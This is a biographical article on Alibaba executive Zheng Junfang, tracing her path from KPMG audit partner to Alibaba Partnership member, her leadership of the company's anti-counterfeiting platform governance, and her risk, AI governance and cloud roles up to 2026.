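# Zheng Junfang: career at Alibaba and role in its risk and AI governance

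## From KPMG to the Alibaba Partnership: career up to December 2015

Zheng Junfang (郑俊芳), who uses the English name Jessie Zheng, is a former audit partner at the accounting firm KPMG who became a senior manager at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group. She joined in 2010 and worked in finance until 2016. In December 2015 she became chief platform governance officer, in charge of policing Alibaba's online marketplaces. In December 2017 she also became chief risk officer, responsible for data and information security, and in July 2021 she became chief customer officer as well. By late 2023 she also held posts in the cloud business and was about to give them up before gradually retiring, according to a Chinese press report relayed in uSMART's *據報阿里雲鄭俊芳將辭任執行董事兼總經理*.

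Alibaba is now a large developer of artificial intelligence. Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026) describes AI as a critical growth engine for the company. A developer of that size settles many safety questions before any outside authority sees them, such as which data its engineers may use, what its systems must refuse to do, and when to hold a product back. Someone has to press for caution against colleagues whose job is to sell, and seniority helps. Zheng gained hers through finance and membership of Alibaba's inner circle. She had also gained experience enforcing rules by fighting counterfeit goods such as handbags, years before AI models were a concern for the company.

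### Thirteen years of auditing, five of finance

Zheng earned a bachelor's degree in accounting at Northeastern University in China and went into auditing. Alibaba (2015) said she spent 13 years at KPMG, which would mean she started there in about 1997. In the Chinese prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing, Alibaba (2019) said she had been an audit partner at KPMG Huazhen, the firm's mainland Chinese practice. Audit partners lead the audit of a client's accounts and are responsible for the firm's opinion on them.

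She moved from KPMG to Alibaba.com, the wholesale site with which the group had begun, in December 2010 as financial vice president. According to her biography in Alibaba's annual report for fiscal 2022, she stayed there until October 2013 and became the group's deputy chief financial officer the following month. The chief financial officer, Maggie Wu, had also been an audit partner at KPMG and had joined through Alibaba.com's finance department. A third KPMG veteran, Walter Kwauk, chaired the board's audit committee from September 2014.

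She was deputy when Alibaba floated in New York in September 2014, raising $25 billion in what was then the largest flotation in history. Her role in it is unclear. Alibaba described her work in a single sentence in 2015, crediting her with heavy involvement in key decisions, "especially in the financial management and support to business operation".

According to Alibaba, Zheng started in platform governance in December 2015 and left the deputy post in June 2016, so she held both jobs for about six months. The same dates appear in the 2019 prospectus and the 2022 report, which makes a misprint unlikely.

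### The Alibaba Partnership

On 8 December 2015 Alibaba announced that Zheng and three other managers had joined the Alibaba Partnership. Unlike KPMG's partnership, it is a group of senior managers inside a listed company. It has firm control over the company's board of directors.

Jack Ma, the other founders and their managers formalised the Alibaba Partnership in July 2010. Many technology companies keep their founders in control by giving them a second class of shares with extra votes. Alibaba instead wanted control to rest with a larger group that would keep renewing itself after the founders left. It drew this contrast in *Alibaba Adds Four Partners to Management Committee*, an article on its own news site, Alizila.

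Alibaba's fiscal 2022 report describes how partners are elected. Existing partners propose a candidate to the partnership committee, which has five to seven partners and at the time included Ma and Joe Tsai, another founder. If the committee backs the candidate, all the partners vote, with one vote each, and at least 75% must approve. With the 30 partners in place before Zheng's election, that would have meant 23 votes. A candidate also needs at least five years' service, a record of contribution to the business, a high standard of integrity, and the qualities of what Alibaba calls a "culture carrier". Once elected, partners must keep a meaningful shareholding. The prospectus shows that Zheng received rights to shares in May 2016 under an investment scheme for partners.

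The Partnership's power lies in its exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of Alibaba's directors. The committee draws up the names, the partners approve them by simple majority, and shareholders vote on them at the annual meeting. If shareholders reject a nominee, the Partnership may appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. If its nominees make up less than a majority of the board, it may appoint enough extra directors to restore that majority without a shareholder vote.

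Zheng had joined Alibaba in December 2010, so she only just met the Partnership's five-year service requirement. It is unclear how strictly Alibaba applied that rule in 2015, because Yu Yongfu, who became a partner alongside her, had joined only in June 2014, when Alibaba bought UCWeb, the browser company Yu ran. Either the rule was looser that year or Alibaba counted Yu's time at UCWeb.

Alibaba presented the election as a change of generation. The new partners were the first since the company went public and brought the total to 34, more than 80% of whom had been born after 1970. The partnership committee said that the newcomers would help to "protect, pass on and enhance" the company's culture. Zheng gained one vote in 34 on future partners and board nominees, but she did not gain a seat on the board. The 2019 prospectus lists her among the senior managers, not the directors. In 2022 she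 was also not on the partnership committee, which chooses the names the other partners vote on.

Alibaba also expects its partners to be "evangelists" for its mission and values, inside and outside the company. Zheng's later public statements, including any interviews about counterfeits or AI, were therefore part of a partner's job and can be read partly as the company's message.

The Alibaba Partnership shrank from 29 members when Alibaba published its fiscal 2022 report to 17 by June 2025, according to Caixin. Zhou Jingren, the head of the company's AI laboratory, joined in October 2025.

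### The dispute over fakes in 2015

The announcement of 8 December described Zheng only as deputy chief financial officer and did not mention counterfeits. By the end of the month she was in charge of Alibaba's work against them, because the company's reputation had suffered that year.

Alibaba's marketplaces mostly carry goods sold by other people. On Taobao, the largest, individuals and small traders post their own listings. If a listing offers a fake, the brand owner can send a takedown notice asking the platform to remove it. This method works poorly at Alibaba's scale. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body that monitors Chinese law and human rights, gave an example in *Alibaba’s Dispute With Officials Highlights Lack of Transparency* (2015). One American brand made several hundred test purchases and reportedly found that 82% of its products on Taobao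 were counterfeit. It was getting up to 3,000 listings removed a month, while roughly 100,000 were on sale at any one time.

The Chinese regulator, the State Administration for Industry and Commerce (SAIC), had raised the matter privately in July 2014. Its officials met senior Alibaba staff and went through five areas of concern: seller registration, supervision of product information, sales management, flaws in the ratings system, and the management of Alibaba's own employees. They also warned of fines. Alibaba did not mention the meeting in its IPO documents two months later, and the SAIC held back its written account to avoid disrupting the IPO.

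The quarrel became public in January 2015. On the 23rd the SAIC published test results showing that only 19 of 51 items bought on Taobao, or 37.25%, were "genuine". The figure was weaker evidence than it looked because the sample was tiny and "not genuine" was a broad category. Of the 32 failures, 22 lacked certification or proper labels, or came from sellers outside the authorised channels, but press reports treated all 32 as counterfeits. Taobao's official social media account then posted an open letter in which an employee accused the responsible SAIC director, by name, of breaking the rules on sampling. The CECC doubted that those rules applied to the test.

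The SAIC responded on 28 January with what it called a white paper, a record of the July meeting that referred to Alibaba's "largest credibility crisis since its founding". The document disappeared from the regulator's website almost immediately, but it had already helped lower the share price by 4.5%, according to Quartz's *The Chinese government has erased a damning report on Alibaba*. Two days later an SAIC spokesman said that the document was not a white paper and had no legal force. On the same day Ma met the head of the agency and promised to spend more money on removing fakes, while Alibaba declared itself "vindicated", according to *Alibaba meets with China regulator, controversial report retracted* (Rajagopalan, Ruwitch and Chan, 2015).

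The retraction settled little about the goods. The SAIC had withdrawn the document's legal standing but not its criticisms, and the agency's test results were still online in late March. American officials continued to cite the affair.

Those officials worked for the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which publishes a yearly list of "notorious markets" for pirated and counterfeit goods. The list has no legal force either, but being on it is embarrassing, and Taobao had been on it until 2012. In its *2015 Out-of-Cycle Review of Notorious Markets* (2015), issued that December, USTR left Alibaba off again but wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" by brand owners' complaints that enforcement was slow, hard to use and opaque. It asked for three changes: a simpler way to register rights and request removals, wider access to a faster takedown procedure that Alibaba offered to some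 brands, and quicker removals and penalties. It also acknowledged that some rights holders reported good cooperation. Alibaba had lobbied hard to stay off the list, according to Reuters' *How Alibaba Has Avoided Being Blacklisted in the U.S* (2015).

### A separate unit, run by a partner

Zheng gave her first interview as chief platform governance officer on 28 December, days after the American warning. *Alibaba to add 200 staff to fight against counterfeit products* (Meng, 2015) reported that she called counterfeits "tumors of society" and a problem for every e-commerce platform, and announced 200 more staff to work with the Chinese authorities. A year earlier, Jonathan Lu, then chief executive, had said in *2014 Counterfeit Report Press Conference Speech* (Lu, 2014) that more than 2,000 people worked on the problem, that Alibaba had spent 1 billion yuan and that it planned to add 200 more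 people. Alibaba gave Meng almost the same figures for staff and spending, but by December 2015 the work had a new head and a different place in the company's structure.

Zheng explained that change about five years later, in Alizila's *Alibaba Group’s Chief Platform Governance Officer on the Importance of IP Protection*. Before she took over, she said, the company had to decide whether intellectual property protection should belong to the business units or be separate from them. She concluded that inside the units it "would be affected by business-development considerations" and would not get enough emphasis. Alibaba therefore set up a separate platform governance department.

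A manager whose targets depend on sales has a conflict of interest, because losing a popular seller, even a dishonest one, makes those targets harder to meet, while the harm to the brand owner isn't counted in anyone's figures. Auditing has long had a similar rule that the people who keep the accounts should not also check them, although Zheng did not make the comparison herself.

Zheng also said that Alibaba needed a partner for the job, someone who could look at the problem with the whole group's strategy in mind. Ma told her that the matter went beyond intellectual property to "the future reputation of Alibaba". This explains why the job went to a partner better than it explains why it went to Zheng, since there were 33 others. One plausible reason is that, as a finance executive, she had no marketplace of her own to defend, but neither she nor Ma is on record as saying so. Alibaba made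 her a partner in the same month it gave her the job, but it is unclear whether it did so with this job in view.

She gave this account from memory to two members of an anti-counterfeiting alliance that Alibaba had founded, and Alibaba published it on its own site. It does not mention the SAIC or the USTR, but the events of 2015 make it hard to believe that the company decided on an independent unit without outside pressure. Those events do not contradict what she said about the choice itself.

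Daniel Zhang, Lu's successor as chief executive, had emphasised different parts of the story some years before that interview, in a speech to Zheng's team when the unit was still new. Zhang had thought of the department's name, and told Zheng on her first day that her real task was to study how the whole market worked. He argued that if the incentives were wrong, more fakes would appear the harder the team fought. He also insisted that the team could not do this alone and needed the people who ran search, customer service and merchandise. The chief difficulty with a separate unit is that it still depends on the businesses to change how their sites work, even though it is free of their sales targets.

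The unit was independent of the business units but not of Alibaba, and for the first six months its head was still a deputy chief financial officer. On 21 December Alibaba had also hired Matthew Bassiur, a security executive at the drug company Pfizer, to run intellectual property enforcement worldwide and deal with international brands. Bassiur was to report to Alibaba's president, Michael Evans, not to Zheng. By the time of Zhang's speech, the company had merged the domestic and global sides of the work.

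## Running platform governance: the campaign against counterfeit goods, 2015 to 2020

Alibaba already had a large anti-counterfeiting operation when Zheng took it over. The company told Meng that the operation had about 2,000 full-time employees and 3,000 part-time volunteers at the time of Zheng's first interview. Zheng could hire her 200 recruits even though Alibaba had said it would strictly limit recruitment that year.

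These figures, like the 1 billion yuan that Alibaba said it had spent, come from the company and are hard to establish precisely. The fact sheet that accompanied Lu's speech a year earlier counted 5,400 volunteers and said the 1 billion yuan had been spent since the start of 2013. By February 2017, Zheng was saying that the company committed 2,000 people and more than 1 billion yuan each year. Either annual spending had roughly doubled while the staff stayed the same size, or Alibaba was reusing a round number.

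Zheng at first ran only the Chinese side of the work. Bassiur, who reported to Evans, took charge of international enforcement in January 2016. Bassiur had prosecuted intellectual property crime at the US Department of Justice and built Apple's anti-counterfeiting programme, according to Alizila's *Alibaba Announces Key Hire in Anti-Counterfeit Fight*, and so was used to dealing with foreign brands and their lawyers. Evans answered the company's critics in Washington, while Zheng dealt mainly with Chinese officials and the brands that came to Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city. Daniel Zhang announced the end of this division in the speech to Zheng's team, probably in spring 2017, saying the company wanted to plan the work as a whole. Zhang did not say whether Bassiur would now report to Zheng, and Evans was still replying to the American government in January 2018.

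### Test purchases and transaction data

To check whether listings were fake, Alibaba paid third parties to buy the items. *Behind Alibaba’s mission to reduce counterfeit goods using big data and technology* (McEleny, 2017) reports that they placed 84,000 orders in 2016 at a cost of more than $12 million, or about $140 an order. The company usually put the budget at about 100 million yuan a year.

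Zhang counted nearly 10 million sellers on the group's sites, so the buyers could test fewer than one in a hundred of them in a year. Alibaba therefore aimed the purchases at products and sellers that already looked suspicious. This was a sensible way to police the sites, but it made the programme a poor measure of how common fakes were, because the failure rate among suspects does not apply to other sellers. In its results sheet for 2017, Alibaba gave the number and cost of the purchases but not the share that turned out to be fake.

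Most of the detection relied on data. Alibaba's analysts used sales records to work back from a shop to its suppliers, and by 2014 they had traced more than 60% of counterfeit watches and jewellery to southern China. Zhang also wanted the team to look for the people behind each account, since an online shop is "also an ID" and what happens there is only the visible part of a business.

Software also screened listings, many of them before they went live. Evans said in May 2016 that Alibaba had blocked or removed about 120 million suspicious listings on Taobao in 2015, and the company later reported 380 million for the year to August 2016. For each listing it took down after a complaint, it removed eight on its own initiative in 2015 and 26 in 2016. Zheng credited the increase partly to better technology. The numbers would also rise if sellers posted more fakes or the software flagged more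 genuine goods by mistake.

### Leads for the police

Alibaba could delete listings for counterfeit goods but had no power to raid the workshops that made them, so it passed its larger cases to the authorities. On 27 February 2017 Zheng published the outcomes. Her team had identified 4,495 cases in 2016 with sales above 50,000 yuan, the threshold for prosecution. The authorities accepted 1,184, and the police found that existing law allowed criminal action in only 469. Alibaba could find criminal verdicts in just 33, less than 1% of the total, according to Huanqiu's *4495条制售假线索仅33例获处罚 阿里呼吁像抓酒驾一样治理假货* (2017).

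Zheng used these discouraging figures about Alibaba's own work to call for heavier sentences and stricter enforcement, on the model of China's campaign against drunk driving, which had worked because drivers came to expect punishment. Ye Zhifei, the head of Alibaba's anti-counterfeiting task force, described a gang that the police had caught making fake Louis Vuitton goods in 2015. A year later, the police raided another workshop and found the same people there.

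The 1% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. Zheng was speaking two months after the end of the year, when many cases can't yet have reached a verdict, and Alibaba counted only verdicts it could find in public sources. It is harder to explain why the authorities took up only about a quarter of the leads. Alibaba blamed vague laws, but some of its leads may also have been weaker than it thought. In June the company told McEleny that it had passed on 1,184 leads, and that there had been 880 arrests and 1,419 premises closed. Those figures make the authorities' record look far better.

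Zhang Mao, the head of China's market regulator, the SAIC, had said on television in August 2016 that Alibaba was "not outside the law" and had to take primary responsibility for fakes, according to *Chinese Regulator Again Calls Out Alibaba for Counterfeit Goods* (Cendrowski, 2016). He praised the company for spending more than $160 million but said that plenty of problems remained. Alibaba declined to comment on the interview and pointed to its record of creating programmes "that produce results". The figures Zheng gave six months later were good evidence that prosecution was weak, but they did not address Zhang Mao's complaint about what Alibaba allowed on its own sites.

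### Takedown notices, honest and malicious

Relations with Western brands were at their worst in Zheng's first months. In April 2016 Alibaba joined the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a lobby group in Washington, and several members, including Gucci America and Michael Kors, quit in protest. The objectors called Alibaba "our most dangerous and damaging adversary" (Rao, 2016, *Alibaba Says Its Future Depends On Fighting Counterfeiters*). The coalition suspended Alibaba within weeks. It also emerged that the coalition's president, Robert Barchiesi, owned Alibaba stock, which makes his 2015 praise for Alibaba's "significant improvements" less credible. Alibaba disagreed with the suspension, and Evans spoke at a coalition event in May in place of Jack Ma, who had withdrawn.

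On 1 July Zheng made her own appeal to the brands at a conference in Hangzhou, asking them and Alibaba to stop criticising each other. "In this battle it's you and me," she said, according to Fortune's *Alibaba Has a New Online System to Remove Fake Goods* (2016). She was there to launch the IP Joint-Force System, an online platform on which brands and Alibaba could identify suspect listings together and get them removed more easily. It extended the "good faith" procedure that Alibaba had introduced in 2015 for selected rights holders. Alibaba promised those rights holders removal within 24 hours, whereas the ordinary rules in 2014 gave an accused seller up to three days to show that the goods were genuine.

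By 2017 Alibaba was handling 97% of all requests within 24 hours, and 83% of those ended in a removal in that time, according to its *Point by Point Rebuttal of USTR Notorious Markets Listing of Taobao* (2018). If that is right, Alibaba met one of the American government's main demands. The company's figures for the programme itself are less convincing. Alizila reported 1,800 participants in December 2015, but the rebuttal gives "more than 1,400" for August 2017 and presents this as strong growth over the previous year. Either the programme had shrunk or Alibaba had changed how it counted participants.

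Fast takedowns can also harm sellers. A trader can easily send a false trademark claim to get a rival's best listing removed, and if the platform removes listings before checking claims, the trader gains even when the claim fails. Zheng told Alizila in about 2020 that a platform has to be fair to buyers and sellers as well as to brands, particularly because a "significant level" of notices were malicious, though she gave no figure. She wanted rules that used economic incentives and deterrents so that "fewer people are tempted to be dishonest".

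Zhang had likewise argued to the team that rules should reward honest behaviour as well as punish fraud. Zhang also told them to treat rights holders as customers, which is in tension with Zheng's insistence on balance when a brand and a seller disagree.

Some of the rules changed incentives. In February 2017 Taobao began to ban any merchant it caught selling fakes three times. Previously the three offences had to involve the same intellectual property right, so a seller could restart the count by switching to another brand's fakes. That month Alibaba also sued a Hangzhou agency, accusing it of filing fraudulent complaints to help its clients against competitors. Alibaba asked for 1.1 million yuan and a public apology.

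This caution also hurt honest complainants. Michel Keck, a painter in Indiana, found copies of her work on T-shirts on AliExpress, Alibaba's site for buyers abroad. She spent ten days filing reports, some through a page that appeared only in Chinese, and Alibaba declined all of them, according to Cendrowski (2016), in *Why Alibaba Can’t Complain About Its Return to the ‘Notorious’ Counterfeit Market*. A painter working alone usually can't hire an agency to assemble the proof, as a large company can.

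### Lawsuits and the alliance with brands

Alibaba then began suing sellers itself, starting with two Taobao traders who sold fake Swarovski watches. Zheng dated the case to December 2016, while the company's results sheet gives January 2017. Alibaba said it was the first time a Chinese e-commerce company had sued counterfeiters on its own platform. In July 2017, Alibaba won a later case over counterfeit cat food sold under a Mars brand.

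Alibaba filed 12 such lawsuits in 2017 and closed 240,000 Taobao stores that year, so the lawsuits can have removed only a tiny share of the offenders. They served as a deterrent, because a trader who loses a shop can try to open another, but a court can also order the trader to pay damages.

On 16 January 2017 Zheng launched the Alibaba Anti-Counterfeiting Alliance (AACA). Zhejiang Online (2017) reported about 20 brands at the launch, including Louis Vuitton, Samsung, Huawei and Ford. Zheng later recalled inviting 30 brands to found the alliance, but 30 was its membership a year after the launch. Zhejiang Online also reported that her nickname inside the company was 灭绝师太, after a merciless abbess in a martial arts novel.

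Zheng promised the alliance's members data and technical support, an open system for working with other parties, priority service, and a say in Alibaba's policies. In return, the brands promised to authenticate suspect goods quickly and explain how to recognise fakes, which Alibaba needed to know and could not easily learn elsewhere. Several provincial police forces backed the alliance.

But membership was by invitation, and because members got priority, other complainants waited longer or got less attention. The USTR raised this in its review for 2017, writing that Alibaba's efforts seemed to favour global brands over small businesses. Alibaba called that "patently false" and listed measures for small firms, such as a simple complaint form that required no account and free places in a scheme it ran with the IACC. Alibaba was still working with the IACC despite the suspension.

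The alliance helped win over some opponents. Kering, the French group that owns Gucci, sued Alibaba in 2015 and became a partner in August 2017. New Balance estimated in 2016 that up to 90% of its products on Taobao were fake or dubious. About four years later, a New Balance brand protection manager interviewed Zheng for the alliance's magazine.

### The notorious markets list and the evidence from outside

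In an October 2016 letter, *2016 Special 301 Out-of-Cycle Review of Notorious Markets* (2016), trade groups urged the USTR to act, citing an "enormous number" of counterfeits on Taobao and AliExpress. On 21 December the agency put Taobao back on its notorious markets list, four years after removing it. It acknowledged Alibaba's recent efforts but called the level of counterfeiting "unacceptably high". One large carmaker had reported that at least 95% of the goods carrying its name on Taobao were suspected fakes.

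According to Quartz, Evans replied that Alibaba had removed more than twice as many infringing listings in 2016 as in 2015, so it was unreasonable to conclude that it had become less effective. The company also suggested that the American political climate had influenced the USTR's decision. But the USTR was objecting to the number of fakes still on sale, which a count of removals does not measure.

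When the USTR listed Taobao again in January 2018, it wrote that Alibaba had offered no objective measure of how many fakes remained or whether there were fewer than before. It was also not persuaded by a fall in takedown requests, which could have had several causes. Alibaba answered that the USTR relied on counts of complaints when they suited its case, did not ask American platforms for comparable data, and had replaced the three recommendations of the previous review with seven new ones. It added that only one trade association had asked for Taobao's listing that year, while others had dropped their objections. According to Fortune (2018), Evans concluded that the agency was "not actually interested in seeing tangible results".

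Alibaba was right that the American evidence was thin. The USTR collected reports from rights holders, who had an interest in a high figure, and did no testing of its own. Gao Feng, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, also said at a news conference that the review for 2017 "lacks concrete evidence and data support", according to China Daily. The USTR did not claim to have found any violation of the law.

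Outsiders measured very little of what Zheng's team did. The SAIC's sample of 51 items predates her appointment, and the brands' percentages were estimates. Cendrowski searched Taobao from inside China in December 2016 and found hundreds or thousands of suspect products for many top brands, though fewer than the year before. The check was informal, but Cendrowski had no obvious stake in the result.

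The figures for removals, response times, police leads and store closures all came from Alibaba. The rate of refunds for suspected fakes, which fell by 32% in 2016, is probably the company's most useful figure because it depends on what buyers received rather than on Alibaba's effort. However, it leaves out buyers who wanted a cheap copy or never noticed that they had one. Fewer people were probably receiving fakes unknowingly by 2017, but no independent source established the size of the drop.

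The official recognition Zheng received does not fill that gap. *Alibaba Executive Recognized for IPR Efforts*, published by Alizila, reports that China's quality inspection authority, the AQSIQ, named her "Outstanding Quality Achiever" for 2016. The AQSIQ cited her team's efforts rather than their results, mentioning the 100 million yuan for test purchases and the data shared with the government, including in a drive against fake small appliances. The AQSIQ was also a partner of Alibaba, having joined an intellectual property working group with the company in 2014. IQDS (2017) reports that a research institute at Wuhan University named her "Best Quality Citizen" for the same year when she visited to lecture and to offer the institute cooperation with Alibaba.

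Taobao was still on the latest American list, the USTR's *2025 Review of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy*, published in March 2026. The review reported that a number of rights holders praised Alibaba's cooperation and investment, but that some of them still found large volumes of fakes. It describes Taobao in 2025, so it is weak evidence about Zheng's years in charge, but some of the complaints are familiar. Rights holders objected to how much proof Taobao demands before removing a listing, especially from copyright owners, whose protection Zheng had named as a priority in about 2020. Some also reported that Taobao had few resources for investigations unless an influential brand was involved.

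Alibaba's other marketplaces have since come under pressure too. In July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products, according to *EU Fines AliExpress EUR 550 Million Over Illegal And Counterfeit Products* (2026). Esfandiari (2026) reported in *Apparel and Footwear Association Urges USTR to Add U.S. Platforms* that an American clothing and footwear association asked the USTR in October to add AliExpress, Alibaba.com, Facebook and Instagram to its next list.

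## Chief risk officer, Alibaba's AI governance and the later posts, 2017 to 2026

Alibaba made Zheng chief risk officer in December 2017, two years after putting her in charge of platform governance, and she kept both jobs. According to Alibaba, she was responsible for "data and information security across our platforms", which would include protecting what the company knew about its customers and their purchases. The role differed from that of a bank's chief risk officer, who usually deals with bad loans and reckless trades.

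The demands of Zheng's two jobs conflicted. Her investigators used sales records to trace counterfeiters and shared data with the police, but she now also had to protect such records from leaks and misuse.

Zheng was not Alibaba's first chief risk officer. Caixin's *Alibaba Reshuffles Partners as E-Commerce Giant’s Restructuring Rolls On* (2023) describes Shao Xiaofeng, who joined the company in 2005, as a former chief risk officer. It is unclear when Shao held the post or whether Zheng succeeded him directly.

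In July 2021 Zheng also became chief customer officer. Trudy Dai, a member of Alibaba's founding team, had held that title from June 2014 to January 2017. Alibaba's biography of Zheng explains her other two posts but not this one. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* (2022) still listed all three of her titles and counted her among the company's senior managers, along with the chief technology officer and the general counsel.

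### What Zheng said about AI

Zheng's only known first-hand statement on AI is in the interview Alizila published about counterfeits. The interview dates from about 2020, since she said in it that 18 years had passed since Alibaba began protecting intellectual property in 2002.

She said AI was getting stronger, but it now had to check short videos and livestreams as well as text and pictures, so the technology for protecting intellectual property had to keep improving. Livestreams are harder to police than ordinary listings because software can block a listing before any buyer sees it, whereas viewers see a fake handbag as soon as a presenter holds it up to the camera.

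Zheng said the technology had to recognise text, images and speech, and needed enough computing power to check, in real time, the "massive inventory of information" that arrived every day. The platform also had to quickly find and remove fakes that got past the first checks. Half of the platform governance team were engineers, she said, because technology and algorithms mattered so much. She gave no headcount, but if the team still had about 2,000 people, the figure she had mentioned in 2017, roughly 1,000 were engineers.

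She said Alibaba needed well-designed rules for its platforms as well as technology, and she spent about as long on the rules as on the software.

All of this concerns the use of AI to catch dishonest sellers on a marketplace. The safety of AI models is a different problem, in which the threat comes from the AI system itself. For example, a chatbot might explain how to make a weapon, or a program acting on a user's behalf might delete files it was supposed to leave alone. Zheng did not discuss such dangers, which is unsurprising because the interview was about counterfeits and took place two years before ChatGPT was released.

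Zheng did not mention software that flags genuine goods by mistake. She came closest when she talked about fairness to sellers, but she was thinking of people who file malicious takedown notices. Software mistakes matter a great deal at Alibaba's scale. If only 1% of the 380 million listings the company stopped in the year to August 2016 had been genuine, it would have wrongly stopped 3.8 million.

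No speech, white-paper preface or other interview by Zheng on AI, algorithms or data security has been found from 2018 to 2023. She may well have spoken at Chinese industry events that are poorly documented online. Her views on the safety of AI models are unknown.

### The AI governance laboratory and the ethics committee

During Zheng's years as chief risk officer, Alibaba set up two bodies to work on AI governance. One was a laboratory for AI governance and sustainable development, known as AAIG. Its founding date is uncertain. uSMART's undated announcement, *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, uses Alibaba's Hong Kong stock code, so the announcement cannot be earlier than the company's listing there in late 2019.

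Much of AAIG's purpose would have been familiar to Zheng's team. Alibaba wanted it to build trust in the digital economy, punish behaviour that harmed merchants and users, and protect innovation. Its researchers worked on combining evidence from different media, such as text and images, and on adversarial learning, which can make a detector harder to fool. Its main product, Green Net (綠網), screened content for potentially harmful or illegal material. Alibaba said the laboratory had more than 100 algorithm engineers, and that Green Net had over 200 uses inside and outside the group and had served more than 10,000 business customers. These figures do not measure Green Net's accuracy.

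AAIG also studied whether algorithms were fair and whether people could understand their decisions, neither of which came up in Zheng's interview. It was therefore looking for faults in the AI as well as in the sellers.

The other body was the technology ethics committee, which Alibaba formed in 2022 under its chief technology officer, Cheng Li. Alizila's *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics* reports that the committee was to design and apply an ethical framework for AI, with rules and ways of holding people to account. It proposed six principles:

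- being human-centric
- inclusiveness and integrity
- safety and reliability
- privacy protection
- being trustable and accountable
- openness and collaboration

These are too general to settle a hard case, so a lot depended on who applied them. Seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy joined the committee, alongside Alibaba's researchers, its legal and compliance teams, and others. Cheng wanted the committee to become "a gatekeeper for tech innovation" but did not say whether it could stop a product.

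Cheng's main example of an ethical problem was a shopping recommendation algorithm that relies on clicks and sales. It favours sellers who are already popular, so small merchants get fewer visitors and fall further behind. Alibaba had responded with a special section for new products and software that picked out promising items from small sellers. Cheng also discussed deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. These were closer to model safety than Zheng's remarks, but still far from the questions that chatbots soon raised.

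No available source gives Zheng a role in AAIG or on the committee, but this is only weak evidence that she had none. AAIG's work overlapped with that of her departments, and her staff may have been among the committee's unnamed members. Still, Cheng, rather than Zheng, explained AI ethics to the public, and he discussed some matters that she was responsible for. He said that each business unit had designated staff for privacy and data security, whereas Zheng had argued against leaving intellectual property work inside the business units. The privacy and data security staff may also have answered to a central team, however.

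Cheng did not stay in the post for long. Alibaba named Wu Zeming chief technology officer in December 2022, and it is unclear who has led the committee since then.

### Who spoke for Alibaba on AI

By 2023 Alibaba had its own large language model, Tongyi Qianwen. In June that year its chief executive, Daniel Zhang, told the Nishan Dialogue, a conference in Qufu, that developing AI quickly and "hitting the brakes for security" were equally important, according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba’s AI development could be stop-and-go*. He called on the whole of society to work together to prevent problems.

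China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023) adds that Zhang praised China's improving laws and wanted the technology to develop in line with social norms. Alibaba had introduced principles for responsible AI use that January.

Zhang had good reason to sound cautious at this event. The organiser, the World Internet Conference, gets most of its money from the Chinese government, and Alibaba's cloud business needs the government's goodwill to win state clients. Zhang also promoted the model in the speech, saying that more than 100,000 customers had applied to use it. The speech is better evidence of what Alibaba wanted officials to hear than of how it made decisions.

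Jack Ma told cloud staff at a meeting in April 2025 that AI should serve people rather than replace them, and should protect the human world, according to Chen (2025) in *AI Should Serve, Not Replace Humans, Alibaba’s Jack Ma Says*. Zheng was working in the cloud business by then, but there is no sign that she spoke publicly about AI.

### Posts in the cloud business and the report of a retirement

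In 2023 Alibaba reorganised into six business groups that were to run independently and could raise their own money. One of them, the Cloud Intelligence Group, led the company's AI development and was preparing for a stock market listing.

When Alibaba published its annual report that July, Zheng was no longer among the group's executive officers, and none of them had the title of chief risk officer. She was still a member of the Alibaba Partnership, which now listed her as a director and chief risk officer of the Cloud Intelligence Group. Of all her titles, this one came closest to responsibility for the safety of AI models. But Alibaba did not describe her duties there, and no source connects her with a decision about a model.

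Zheng's years in finance may explain the move, since a business preparing to list needs people who know about accounts and controls.

In late 2023 the Chinese outlet Baobian (豹变), citing unnamed sources, reported that Zheng would resign as executive director and general manager of Alibaba Cloud Computing, one of the companies in the cloud business. According to uSMART, which relayed the report, she might then retire gradually, giving up her posts as the cloud group's chief risk officer and finance chief and no longer running any part of the business. The cloud group had just changed leaders for the second time in a year, when Eddie Wu, Alibaba's new chief executive, took over in September.

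Alibaba's later lists of partners do not support the prediction that she would retire:

| Alibaba's list of partners | Zheng's post | Shao's post |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 report | Group chief risk officer, chief platform governance officer and chief customer officer | Senior vice president |
| Fiscal 2023 report | Director and chief risk officer, Cloud Intelligence Group | Senior vice president |
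| Fiscal 2024 report | Director and chief financial officer, Cloud Intelligence Group | Executive vice president; chairman of the Group Risk Management Committee |
| List of 17 partners, 2025 | Chief strategy officer, Cloud Intelligence Group | Executive vice president; chairman of the Group Risk Management Committee |
| Fiscal 2026 report | Chief strategy officer, Cloud Intelligence Group | No longer a partner |

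Baobian was partly right. By the time Alibaba published its fiscal 2024 report, Zheng was no longer chief risk officer, and by 2025 she was no longer finance chief either. But Alibaba then listed her as chief strategy officer, and its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) still lists her in that post. Either she changed her plans or Baobian's sources were wrong about them. Alibaba's lists confirm her posts only on the dates they were published, so it isn't clear exactly when she changed posts.

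The title of director also disappeared from her entry in 2025. This probably means little, because Alibaba removed most such directorships from the table at the same time. The entry for Jane Jiang, the chief people officer, listed three in 2024 and none in 2025.

Members of the Partnership do not necessarily still work full time. Judy Tong, a former chief people officer, appears on the 2026 list only as a partner. Zheng, though, had a named job in the business every year. She also remained a partner through a large cut in membership. Nine partners, including Daniel Zhang, left in the year to March 2025, and most of them had already given up important roles or moved to secondary ones, according to *Alibaba Thins Partnership Ranks by a Third* (Chen, 2025).

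Judging by title alone, Zheng has moved from controlling risk to planning growth, but Alibaba has not explained what its cloud strategy chief does. The company planned to invest more than 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, so the work may well include decisions about how to spend that money.

### Responsibility for risk and AI in 2026

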